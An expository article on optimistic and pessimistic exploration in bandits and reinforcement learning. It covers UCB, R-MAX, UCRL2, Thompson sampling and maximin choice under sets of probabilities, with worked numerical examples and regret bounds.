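# Optimism versus pessimism in exploration by learning agents

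## Exploration, regret and the two attitudes to uncertainty

When an agent learns by acting, its data depend on the actions it chooses. A doctor who prescribes one drug learns how the patient responds to that drug, but not how the patient would have responded to another. Each decision therefore affects both the immediate reward and the information available for later decisions. *Exploration* means choosing an action partly to learn from it, even though it may bring less immediate reward. *Exploitation* means choosing whatever looks best on present knowledge. The two often conflict, and how an agent resolves the conflict depends heavily on whether it assumes the best or the worst about the value of actions it has hardly tried.

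### Bandits, policies and regret

The simplest setting for this conflict is the *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions (arms) and sees only that action's outcome. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing a row of them learns about each machine only by paying to pull its lever. The number of rounds is the *horizon*, so a gambler with 100 coins has a horizon of 100. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything the agent has seen so far, such as "stay with a machine while it pays and move on when it doesn't".

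In many problems an action also changes the situation in which the agent acts next. A *Markov decision process* describes such a problem using states, actions, rewards and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state that does not depend on earlier history. A bandit is the special case with a single state and episodes one step long. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with a starting state, a good state and a bad state. The agent receives a reward of 1 for leaving the good state and 0 for every other step, and both the good and the bad state lead back to the start. From the start, one action reaches the good state with probability p and the bad state otherwise; the other action swaps those two probabilities. An agent that knows that p is 0.8 should always take the first action.

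*Regret* is the reward that a stated benchmark would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. For bandits, the usual benchmark is pulling the arm with the highest mean reward in every round. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) use this benchmark in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. They look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

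One of their examples shows why an agent has to explore deliberately to achieve this. The first arm always pays 1/2, while the second, better arm pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The agent tries each arm once and from then on pulls whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the second arm pays 0 on its only trial and the agent never pulls it again, losing on average a quarter of a unit per round relative to the better arm. The agent takes its estimates at face value, with no deliberate pessimism, but one unlucky pull makes it stop collecting the data that would correct its estimate. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to partial feedback, since the same greedy rule would work well if the agent saw what both arms would have paid in each round.

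### One known arm and one unknown arm

A slightly altered version of this problem separates the two attitudes. An agent chooses between two arms in each of 100 rounds. It knows that one arm gives an average reward of 0.5. The other arm gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The value of p is fixed, but the agent knows only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

An agent that ranks the arms by their upper bounds compares 0.9 with 0.5 and takes the unknown arm. An agent that ranks them by their lower bounds compares 0.1 with 0.5 and takes the known arm. Both have the same information and neither has miscalculated. Specialists call the upper-bound approach *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes it as a general method in which the agent considers all the environments consistent with the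 data and acts as if it were in the most favourable one. Here that is the environment with p = 0.9.

Over 100 pulls, choosing the wrong arm leads to the same expected regret in either case. If p is 0.9, an agent that always pulls the known arm earns 50 in expectation, while the unknown arm would have earned 90, so its regret is 40. If p is 0.1, an agent that always pulls the unknown arm earns 10 in expectation, while the known arm would have earned 50, so its regret is also 40. But only the agent pulling the unknown arm gets evidence about p, which it can use to decide whether to switch arms.

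A policy can also sit between the two. The *trial rule* pulls the unknown arm ten times, keeps it for the remaining 90 rounds if it has succeeded at least six times, and otherwise switches to the known arm for good. It belongs to a family that Foster and Rakhlin describe under the name explore-then-commit. There is nothing special about ten and six, but the numbers are easy to work with:

| True p | Chance that the rule keeps the unknown arm | Expected total over 100 rounds | Always pulling the better arm |
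|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 89.9 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 7,000 | 46.0 | 50 |

At p = 0.1, almost all of the loss of 4 comes from the ten trial pulls. At p = 0.5, the rule keeps a mediocre arm more than a third of the time, but this causes no loss because the arms are equally good.

The bounds 0.1 and 0.9 were given in the problem, but more often an agent must estimate its bounds from data. It can use a *confidence interval*, a range, computed from a sample, that contains the true mean with a stated probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) gives an interval that extends √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) on either side of the average of n pulls and misses the true mean with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, six successes in ten pulls give an interval from 0.17 to 1, sixty in a hundred give 0.46 to 0.74, and six hundred in a thousand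 give 0.56 to 0.64. The intervals must be somewhat wider if the agent uses its results to decide how often to pull an arm.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) compares two simple rules that use the ends of such intervals. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) picks the arm whose interval has the highest upper end, and the lower confidence bound rule (LCB) picks the arm whose interval has the highest lower end. After sixty successes in a hundred pulls, the two rules still disagree about the unknown arm, because the lower end of its interval (0.46) is below 0.5 and the upper end (0.74) is above it, but after six hundred successes in a thousand pulls they agree.

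### Sets of probabilities

So far p has been a number that the agent does not know. Following the economist Frank Knight, economists and philosophers also distinguish *risk*, where the agent knows the probabilities, from *ambiguity*, where it does not express its uncertainty as a single probability distribution. A bet on a roulette wheel involves risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) gives whether a particular party will hold the US presidency in six years as an example of ambiguity.

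People often treat the two differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents the classic case, due to Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue makes sense of both choices for someone who maximises expected winnings, because the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the opposite. (Some experiments suggest that the pattern is rarer than its fame implies.)

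A *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, does make sense of them. The encyclopedia compares it to a committee whose members each hold their own opinion. For the urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, while their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3. For the two-armed problem, the credal set of the unknown arm contains every p from 0.1 to 0.9. Requiring convexity makes no difference here, because Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, shows that adding mixtures of a set's members never changes the worst-case expected reward of any action.

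An agent with a credal set still needs a way to choose. The *maximin* criterion picks the option with the highest worst-case expected reward, and *maximax* picks the option with the highest best-case expected reward. On Ellsberg's urn, maximin produces the common pattern, because the worst-case expected reward is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Maximin selects a bet that pays 2.35 whichever side comes up. Maximax selects one that pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, because its expected value could be as high as 0.72 × 4 = 2.88. A third bet, which pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, has an expected value between 2.28 and 2.70, and maximin rejects it because 2.28 is less than 2.35.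 Yet for every probability in the range, some other bet on the list has a higher expected value than the sure 2.35, so maximising expected value under any one of those probabilities, however pessimistic, would never lead to maximin's choice.

### Three things called pessimism

Pessimism, broadly, means valuing an action or policy at the lowest value consistent with the data or the model. Writers use the word for at least three practices that have similar formulas but quite different reasons behind them, so an argument for one may not support another.

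Sometimes pessimism is a statistical allowance for small samples rather than a matter of temperament. Suppose an analyst has records of many treatments, a few of them tried only twice. Some of those few will look excellent by luck, so picking the treatment with the highest average tends to pick the luckiest. Ranking treatments by their lower confidence bounds guards against this. Sentenac and colleagues trace the difficulty of learning from fixed data to the same source, since poor coverage of the environment leads to overestimates, which lead to bad policies. The allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times a treatment has been tried, and after a thousand trials it hardly matters.

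Pessimism can also be an attitude to ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse agent, as Grau-Moya and colleagues define it, keeps several prior beliefs about the world and values each action by the lowest expected reward that any of them gives. It may agree with an optimist about every fact and interval but choose differently, just as two people can agree about Ellsberg's urn and bet differently. In their account, the agent's beliefs converge as observations accumulate, until taking the minimum over them changes nothing. But the agent has to make those observations, and in a bandit its attitude to ambiguity affects whether it does.

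The remaining use treats nature as an adversary. In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a given set, and the agent seeks the policy that does best against the worst of them. Grand-Clément analyses this as a game between two players. In his three-state example, suppose the opponent sets the transition probability p after learning the agent's policy. If the agent always takes the first action, the opponent sets p to 0 and the agent never reaches the good state. If the agent instead chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the opponent cannot foresee the toss, it reaches the good state half the time whatever p is.

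An adversary can also make a new choice in every round. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies *robust bandits*, in which each arm has an unknown credal set and the adversary picks a distribution from it each time the agent pulls the arm. Infra-Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses assign credal sets to outcomes, face problems of this kind. Suppose the unknown arm's credal set really is the full range of success probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Ten successes in a row then guarantee nothing about the eleventh pull, because the adversary may have used 0.9 for the first ten and may now use 0.1.

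The benchmark changes as well. Kosoy and Pathak compare the agent with the best worst-case value, V*, that someone who knew the true credal sets could secure in each round:

R(T) = T × V* − expected total reward over T rounds.

With these two arms, V* is the larger of 0.5 and 0.1, so an agent that pulls the known arm 100 times has a regret of 0. The same choices had a regret of 40 when measured against the better arm with p fixed at 0.9, so a regret figure means very little without its benchmark.

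An ambiguity-averse agent and an agent with a real opponent may compute the same minimum. Kosoy notes that the mathematics is that of a zero-sum game in both cases, but the "opponent" may be an actual agent or only a way of representing caution about uncertainty that nobody can quantify. The difference matters when judging whether the caution is worthwhile. A chess player has good reason to expect the strongest reply, but an agent that plans as if the weather were also an opponent may give up a lot for protection it doesn't need. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, offers some early evidence of this. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) cites experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which maximising the worst-case return did more harm than good.

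*Risk aversion* differs from all of these because it is a dislike of variable rewards even when the agent knows all the probabilities. Grau-Moya and colleagues give the example of an agent that subtracts the variance of the reward from its mean. If it must choose between a box that pays 0 for certain and a box whose reward has mean 0 and variance 1, it takes the certain 0. An agent averse only to ambiguity is indifferent between the boxes because neither is ambiguous.

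The two-armed problem shows the reverse case, in which the maximin agent is more cautious on a single pull. If the known arm returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a risk-averse agent has a single prior over p that is symmetric around 0.5, then one pull of either arm has probability one half of returning a 1. Risk aversion therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the known arm on a single pull. Over many pulls it would, because all the pulls of the unknown arm share the same p. A maximin agent prefers the known arm from the start, because that arm's worst-case expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the unknown arm.

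The two-armed problem doesn't settle when each attitude helps or harms an agent that learns from its own actions. The answer depends on conditions that the problem assumes: the agent can still gather data, it has 100 rounds to use what it learns, and p stays constant.

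## How optimism leads an agent to explore

If an action looks attractive only because the agent knows little about it, trying it will either show that it is good or make it look worse. Most of the theory of optimistic exploration relies on this observation to bound the number of serious mistakes an agent can make.

### The UCB rule in numbers

The version of UCB in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) is UCB1, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002. The agent pulls every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest index:

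index in round t = average reward of the arm so far + √(3 ln t / 2n),

where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm.

The second term comes from the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, under which the true mean exceeds the average by more than √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) with probability at most δ. UCB1 sets δ to 1/t³, which makes ln(1/δ) equal to 3 ln t. If δ were fixed at a value such as 0.05, the bounds would keep failing, because the agent relies on them in every round.

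Hoeffding's inequality also assumes a sample size chosen in advance, but under UCB the number of times an arm is pulled depends on its earlier rewards. *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017) handles this by adding up the failure probabilities for every possible value of n. In round t there are fewer than t such values, so a given bound fails with probability at most t × 1/t³ = 1/t². Over all rounds these probabilities add up to less than 1.65, however long the agent runs.

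Take Foster and Rakhlin's example again, with a first arm that always pays 0.5 and a second that pays 1 with probability 3/4. Suppose the second arm pays 0 on its first trial, which would put a greedy agent off it for good, and 1 on the next two:

| Round | Index of first arm | Index of second arm | Arm pulled | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 + 1.28 = 1.78 | 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 | first | 0.5 |
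| 4 | 0.50 + 1.02 = 1.52 | 0 + 1.44 = 1.44 | first | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40 | 0 + 1.55 = 1.55 | second | 1 |
| 6 | 0.50 + 0.95 = 1.45 | 0.50 + 1.16 = 1.66 | second | 1 |
| 7 | 0.50 + 0.99 = 1.49 | 0.67 + 0.99 = 1.65 | second | |

The indices exceed 1 even though no reward does, but only their order matters. Between rounds 3 and 5 the agent learned nothing about the second arm, yet that arm's index rose from 1.28 to 1.55 because ln t grew while n stayed at 1. The index of an arm that isn't chosen keeps rising, so UCB always tries the arm again eventually.

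### Why an optimistic choice is right or informative

Let μ* be the mean of the best arm and μ the mean of the arm that the agent pulls, and suppose that all the confidence bounds hold. The best arm's index is then at least μ*. Since the agent pulled the arm with the highest index, that arm's index is at least μ* too. The expected loss in that round, μ* − μ, is therefore no larger than the width of the pulled arm's confidence interval:

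μ* − μ ≤ 2√(3 ln t / 2n).

If the confidence intervals contain the true mean rewards, the expected loss from pulling the arm with the highest upper bound is at most the width of that arm's interval. So either the loss is small, or the interval is wide and the pull narrows it. Foster and Rakhlin use this inequality to derive their regret bound for UCB.

It also limits how often the agent can pull an inferior arm. If an arm's mean is below the best by a gap Δ, the agent can choose it only while n ≤ 6 ln t / Δ², unless a bound has failed. Allowing for one last pull and for failed bounds, the expected number of pulls in T rounds is at most 6 ln T / Δ² + 4.3. Each pull costs Δ, so the regret against always pulling the best arm is at most the sum, over the inferior arms, of

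6 ln T / Δ + 4.3Δ.

In the example the gap is 0.25, so the bound on UCB's regret is about 222 after 10,000 rounds and 333 after a million. The greedy agent's expected regret against the same benchmark is at least about 625 after 10,000 rounds and 62,500 after a million. At 100 rounds the UCB bound is useless, because it allows more than 400 pulls of the inferior arm.

No policy that does well on every problem can improve on logarithmic growth. In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) consider rewards with Gaussian noise of variance 1. In this setting, a well-tuned UCB has regret close to the sum of 2 ln T / Δ over the inferior arms when T is large. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that this is the lowest possible regret for any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem. This condition excludes policies such as always pulling the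 first arm, which has zero regret whenever the first arm happens to be best.

When Δ is tiny, 6 ln T / Δ is huge and the bound says little. A second bound avoids the gaps by adding up the interval widths. For an arm that the agent pulls m times, the sum of 1/√n over its pulls is at most about 2√m. With K arms and T rounds, the total of the √m terms is largest when the agent pulls all the arms equally often, and it then equals √(KT). The regret is therefore at most about

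4√(3 ln T / 2) × √(KT),

plus a term of order K for the first pulls and the failed bounds.

Foster and Rakhlin prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some problem. To see why, suppose that one arm is better than the rest by about √(K/T). Each arm gets T/K pulls on average, which is too few to detect so small a difference reliably. The agent therefore often misses the better arm and loses reward of order T × √(K/T) = √(KT). Foster and Rakhlin also note that finer confidence intervals remove the logarithmic factor from UCB's bound. The logarithmic regret bound is compatible with the square-root one because it keeps the gaps fixed as T grows, while the square-root bound allows the worst gaps for each T.

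### From arms to states

In a Markov decision process, the value of an untried action also depends on where it leads. The R-MAX algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) handles this by adding a fictitious state to the agent's model. Until the agent has tried a state–action pair a preset number of times, it assumes that the pair yields the maximum possible reward, Rmax, and leads to the fictitious state, where every later step also yields Rmax. The agent computes the best plan for a fixed number of steps in this model and carries it out. Once it has tried a pair enough times, it replaces these assumptions with the frequencies it has observed and plans again.

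Brafman and Tennenholtz prove a version of "right or informative" for this rule. For any margin α, one of two things is true of each plan: either its average reward is within α of the optimum, or it has a probability of at least α/Rmax of reaching an unknown pair. The proof compares the model with reality. The plan's value in the model is at least the true optimum, because the fiction only ever raises rewards. Along any path that avoids unknown pairs, model and reality give the same reward. So the plan can fall short of its promised value only through paths that reach an unknown pair, and those paths teach the agent something. (The argument treats the known pairs as exactly right; a separate lemma covers small errors.)

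There are finitely many pairs and each needs finitely many visits, so the learning phase has a limit. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that this limit is polynomial in the size of the problem, but very large. With six states, plans of ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, their formula requires about 14 billion visits to each pair.

They prove all this for games against an adversary, which include Markov decision processes as a special case. The agent assumes the best about what it has not yet learned and the worst about its opponent's moves. To stop the agent from learning, an opponent has to keep it among the known pairs, where the model is accurate and the agent receives about the reward it planned for. Imprecise UCB, an algorithm for robust bandits, uses the same combination.

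R-MAX treats every state–action pair as either known or unknown. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, an algorithm that uses confidence intervals instead and works in episodes. At the start of each episode, the agent estimates all the rewards and transition probabilities and considers every Markov decision process that lies within the confidence intervals around those estimates. It picks the process and policy that together give the highest average reward. The agent uses this policy until it has doubled its number of visits to some state–action pair, then starts a new episode.

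Jaksch and colleagues reduce the search through infinitely many processes to a small change in ordinary planning. For each state-action pair, the agent shifts as much probability as the interval allows to the most valuable next state, taking it from the least valuable ones. With S states and A actions, each planning sweep takes at most about S²A operations.

Their benchmark is the best achievable average reward, multiplied by the number of steps T. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

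34 × D × S × √(A T ln(T/δ)).

Here D is the *diameter*, the largest average number of steps that the quickest route takes from one state to another. It matters because one experiment can land the agent in a poor region that takes D steps to leave. Jaksch and colleagues also show that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(DSAT) on some process, which is a factor of √(DS) below their upper bound. The constants are again large. With six states, two actions, a diameter of 5 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound takes about 43 million steps to fall below T, the most that an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 could lose.

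A later family of algorithms drops the search over models. The agent plans with its estimates as they are but adds an *exploration bonus* to the reward of each pair, larger for pairs it has seldom tried. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, treat the standard example, UCB-VI, as the extension of UCB to states. In episodes of H steps, with rewards of at most 1 per step, the agent works backwards from the last step:

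optimistic value of a pair = estimated reward + bonus + estimated average of the optimistic value at the next step,

with a ceiling of H. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a bonus that, without its correction for approximate visit counts, is (H + 1)√(ln(8SAHE/δ) / 2n) for n visits and E episodes.

The proof that these values are optimistic also works backwards from the last step. No reward remains after that step, so the optimistic and true values are both 0. If the optimistic values at one step are at least the true optimal ones, then only an estimation error could make them too low at the step before, and the bonus is large enough to cover that error. Because the values are optimistic, an episode's regret against the optimal policy is at most the gap between the optimistic value and the true value of the policy the agent followed. That gap comes mostly from the bonuses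 along the agent's path, and these shrink with each visit.

Recent work has tightened these bounds a great deal. Chen and colleagues report that model-based algorithms can reach the statistical optimum even when data are scarce, while standard versions of Q-learning, which keeps no model, fall short in some regimes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, settle how much harder long episodes make the problem when the total reward per episode is at most 1 and the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Their bonus-based algorithm has regret against the optimal policy of order √(SAE) + S⁸A³, up to logarithmic factors that do not depend on episode length. The first term matches the lower bound for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a situation before it acts but cannot influence the next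 one. So, with enough episodes, planning ahead adds almost nothing to the statistical difficulty. But for six states and two actions, the second term is about 13 million, and the first exceeds it only after more than ten trillion episodes. An earlier bound that grows with the logarithm of the episode length is much lower for any realistic problem.

### Exploring many steps deep

A bonus at a distant state raises the planned value of every state on the way to it. An optimistic agent can therefore give up reward over many steps to reach something it has never seen.

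*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with six states in a row. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0 per step. Each of the next four states gives a reward of −1 per step. The state at the right end gives either +1 or −1 per step, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent can move one state left or right at a time, or stay at either end by trying to move past it.

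A common alternative to optimism is *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but with probability ε picks one at random. If ε is 0.1 and the agent estimates that moving left is best in every state, it moves right on only 5% of its steps. It needs about 2.9 million steps on average to reach the right end for the first time, and each extra state multiplies that number by roughly 19. An agent that always moved at random would get there in 30 steps on average, but it would never use what it found. *Exploration Potential* (2016) calls ε-greedy a poor exploration strategy, although the leading deep reinforcement learning systems of the time relied on it.

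An optimistic agent assumes that the last state gives a reward of +1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, it expects to lose 3.1 on the walk and gain 5.9 in the last state, so it sets off at once and arrives in five steps. If the reward there turns out to be −1, the agent walks back and never visits that state again, having lost 9 units of undiscounted reward.

An agent that instead maximises expected discounted reward, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely, stays at the left end forever and never finds out whether it was right. Staying is correct by its own standards, because the walk has an expected value of about −1.4, even allowing for the option of turning back. With a discount factor of 0.99 it would make the walk too, because later rewards would count for more.

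Sunehag and Hutter's argument for optimism starts from this dependence on the planning horizon. In their setup, the designer cares about reward over a long period, but planning over all of it is impractical, so the agent plans over a shorter one. For example, it might plan over a single game of Pac-Man when it will play a thousand. An agent that maximises expected reward over one game undervalues learning that would help in the other 999, and optimism partly makes up for this.

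### Optimism in environments of any kind

Sunehag and Hutter drop the assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process. In the simplest version, the agent has a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. It picks the environment in which it could get the most reward and follows the best policy for it until an observation contradicts that environment. It then removes every environment that its observations have ruled out and picks again.

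The list is finite, so the contradictions eventually stop. From then on, the chosen environment correctly predicts everything that happens, including the rewards. It was the most favourable environment left on a list that included the true one, so those rewards are at least as high as the best the true environment allows. The agent therefore acts optimally even if its hypothesis is false.

With M environments and a discount factor γ, the agent can be more than ε below the optimal value for at most

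(M − 1) × ln(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is about 46 steps for each refuted environment. Long lists make the bound useless, so Sunehag and Hutter also build environments out of *laws*, each of which predicts part of the next observation. Twenty yes-or-no features that never change make about a million possible environments but need only 40 laws, and a single observation can refute a law along with every environment that contains it. The bound falls from about 48 million steps to 921.

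Sunehag and Hutter also defend optimism as rational. The usual axioms require an agent that accepts a bet to reject the opposite bet, unless it is indifferent, and they lead to a single probability distribution. Sunehag and Hutter let the agent accept either side. The resulting agent has a set of distributions and accepts a bet if its expected value is positive under at least one of them. Reversing the roles of acceptance and rejection gives the pessimistic counterpart. Taking both sides of a bet at once could mean a sure loss, but they reply that a learning agent takes bets one at a time and sees the outcome only of those it accepts, so a bet that looks poor on its own can prove worthwhile later.

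Optimism does not protect an agent from irreversible mistakes. In an example from Hutter, one of two actions leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to the minimum, and nothing indicates which is which, so no agent can guarantee a good result. Sunehag and Hutter's bound compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current situation, so an agent that destroys itself on the first step satisfies the bound. They suggest that the agent could first use a pessimistic rule to exclude every action that might be disastrous, then choose optimistically among the rest, but in Hutter's example this rule would exclude both actions.

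### The price of planning and the need for realizability

For a few thousand states, optimistic planning takes about as much computation as ordinary planning. But twenty yes-or-no features make about a million states, and S² is then about a trillion. In general environments, the agent would have to search over all policies and all hypotheses together. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of a discount factor of 0.99999, which makes about 100,000 future steps matter. Simulating that many steps before every action is infeasible.

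The guarantees also depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the unknown arm in the two-armed problem succeeds with probability 0.9, but the agent believes the probability is between 0.1 and 0.4. Its most optimistic value for that arm is then below the known arm's 0.5, so it never pulls the unknown arm, just as a pessimistic agent never would.

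R-MAX has a similar weakness because the agent must know the maximum reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest starting with a guess and raising it whenever the agent sees a reward that large, but they note that this needs more rigorous justification. A guess that is too low could keep the agent from finding the rewards that would correct it.

The hypotheses can also all be false when the environment changes. Jaksch and colleagues show that UCRL2 can handle a known number of changes by discarding its data on a schedule. Its regret relative to the best policy for each period then grows as T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with √T in a fixed environment.

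### An arm worth pulling only for information

Optimism can explore badly even when the agent's hypotheses include the truth and it has unlimited computation. The "right or informative" argument guarantees that an agent that chooses poorly will learn something about the action it took. But it might have learned more, and lost less reward overall, by taking a different action.

Lattimore and Szepesvári show this with a *linear bandit*, in which the arms' rewards depend on shared unknown numbers. In one version of their example, there are two such numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, and three arms with mean rewards

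- θ₁ for the first arm,
- θ₂ for the second,
- (1 − ε)θ₁ + 16εθ₂ for the third,

where ε is small. In truth θ₁ is 1 and θ₂ is 0, so the means are 1, 0 and 1 − ε. The first arm is best, but the third would be better if θ₂ were above 1/16. The agent has to rule that out.

Pulling the third arm is a slow way to do this. Its mean differs from the first arm's by only ε, so the agent needs on the order of ln T / ε² pulls to tell them apart. Each pull adds ε to the regret, for a total of order ln T / ε. A pull of the second arm adds a full unit of regret but measures θ₂ directly, so about 512 ln T pulls are enough, however small ε is.

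An optimistic agent doesn't make all those pulls. After it pulls the second arm at most about 8 ln T times (with the confidence sets that Lattimore and Szepesvári assume for this version), the arm's upper bound is below 1, and the agent drops it. The agent is right about the arm's reward, but it has given up its best source of information about the other two. It then has to rely on the third arm for that information, so its regret against always pulling the first arm can exceed the best achievable regret by any factor if ε is small enough.

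Lattimore and Szepesvári conclude that optimistic algorithms are "fundamentally flawed" for such problems, but their result concerns only the constant in front of ln T as T grows without limit, and they acknowledge that optimism is close to optimal in the worst case. The example also needs arms that carry information about each other. When arms are independent, UCB can reach the Lai–Robbins limit. Shared structure is common outside textbook bandits, though, so the counterexample is hard to dismiss.

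### Sampling a hypothesis, and paying for information

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores without optimism. The agent keeps a probability distribution over hypotheses, draws one at random and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Suppose the agent in the two-armed problem starts with a uniform distribution for p between 0.1 and 0.9. Its first draw is above 0.5 half the time, so it is as likely to pull the unknown arm as the known one. After ten failures on the unknown arm, the chance of a draw above 0.5 is about 1 in 640. The agent explores less as evidence builds up, without using confidence bounds.

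Thompson sampling can also explore in depth if the agent keeps each hypothesis long enough to act on it. In the six-state line, an agent that thinks +1 and −1 equally likely will draw +1 half the time and then walk all the way to the right. An agent that had the same beliefs but maximised expected reward, with a discount factor of 0.9, would stay at home. For general environments, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the value of a variant of Thompson sampling converges in mean to the optimal value. The variant's regret also grows more slowly than time if the agent can recover from its mistakes, a condition that excludes traps such as Hutter's.

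But Thompson sampling does no better than optimism on the three-arm problem. Once the agent has a fairly good estimate of θ₂, it almost never draws a hypothesis in which the second arm is best, so it almost never pulls that arm. Lattimore and Szepesvári instead estimate the gaps roughly, calculate how many pulls of each arm would identify the best one with the least lost reward, and make those pulls, switching to UCB if the estimates prove wrong. They call this method "extraordinarily naive", but it reaches the optimal rate for large T.

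*Information-directed sampling* is a more flexible way to give up reward for information. The agent chooses its actions, at random if necessary, to minimise the ratio of its squared expected regret to the information it expects to gain. It can therefore pull an arm it knows is poor if that arm reveals enough about the others. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) tests several rules on a three-arm problem of this kind. Its LinIMED algorithms, whose index resembles a simplified form of that ratio, had much lower regret than linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, and one of them did about as well as information-directed sampling.

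## How worst-case choice stops an agent from learning

In the two-armed problem, the agent that ranks arms by their lower bounds pulls the known arm. It learns nothing about p from that pull, so it makes the same choice in every later round. The unknown arm's low lower bound keeps the agent from collecting the only data that could raise it. If p is 0.9, the agent loses 0.4 per round relative to always pulling the better arm.

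Overestimates, by contrast, correct themselves, because the agent pulls the arm and sees it disappoint.

### A few free samples

Some initial data helps less than one might expect. Suppose the agent starts with the results of ten pulls of the unknown arm and uses the 95% Hoeffding interval. The lower end of the interval is the average minus 0.43, which exceeds 0.5 only if all ten pulls succeed. Even at p = 0.9, this happens only 35% of the time. Otherwise, the agent returns to the known arm for good. A greedy agent needs only six successes, so it would wrongly reject the arm about once in 600 runs. With twenty initial pulls, the pessimistic agent still rejects the arm 13% of the time.

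Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. They imagine a sequence of customers who choose between two products. Each customer reads all earlier reviews, picks a product and leaves a review, and there are N₀ reviews of each product to begin with. If every customer ranks the products by lower confidence bounds, and the two products are close in quality, then with probability of at least order 1/√N₀ nobody ever picks the better one. The expected regret against always picking the better product therefore grows in proportion to the number of customers. (N₀ must be large enough, relative to the degree of pessimism, for the initial intervals to be informative.)

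Customers who go by plain averages have a failure bound of the same order as pessimistic customers. This makes sense because both products start with the same number of reviews, so pessimism lowers both averages by the same amount. In the two-armed problem, pessimism lowers only the unknown arm's estimate, because the known arm's value is not uncertain.

A few optimists are enough to restore learning, since everyone can read their reviews. Banihashem and colleagues show that if a fraction q of the customers rank by upper bounds, and the width of the intervals grows suitably with the number of customers T, the regret is at most of order ln T / q.

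### Why looking ahead doesn't help

The agent so far has compared single pulls. A more sophisticated one could compare whole policies over 100 rounds, taking into account that early pulls inform later ones. It would then consider the trial rule, which pulls the unknown arm ten times and keeps it after six or more successes. If K is the probability of keeping the arm, the rule's expected total is

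50 + (p − 0.5) × (10 + 90K).

For p from 0.1 to 0.9, this value is lowest at p = 0.1, where it is 46.0. Never trying the arm guarantees 50, so an agent that applies maximin to whole policies also declines to try it, even though the trial would yield 89.9 if p were 0.9.

A better-designed trial would not change the agent's choice. At p = 0.1, each pull of the unknown arm yields 0.4 less in expectation than the known arm, so a policy with any chance of pulling it guarantees less than 50. Even with a million rounds, a maximin agent would still reject a policy that tries the arm a thousand times and keeps it only after at least 600 successes. That policy risks an expected loss of about 400 for a possible gain of about 400,000.

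The agent rejects the trial because it takes the worst case over everything it might learn. It judges the trial as if p were 0.1, in which case the trial can only lead it back to the known arm, which it could have pulled all along. The information is valuable only in cases that the criterion ignores. An agent with a single prior would weigh the possible values of p by their probability. If it thought that p was either 0.9 or 0.1, it would prefer the ten-pull trial to never trying as long as it gave 0.9 a probability above about 9%. In the million-round version, a probability of one in a thousand would be enough.

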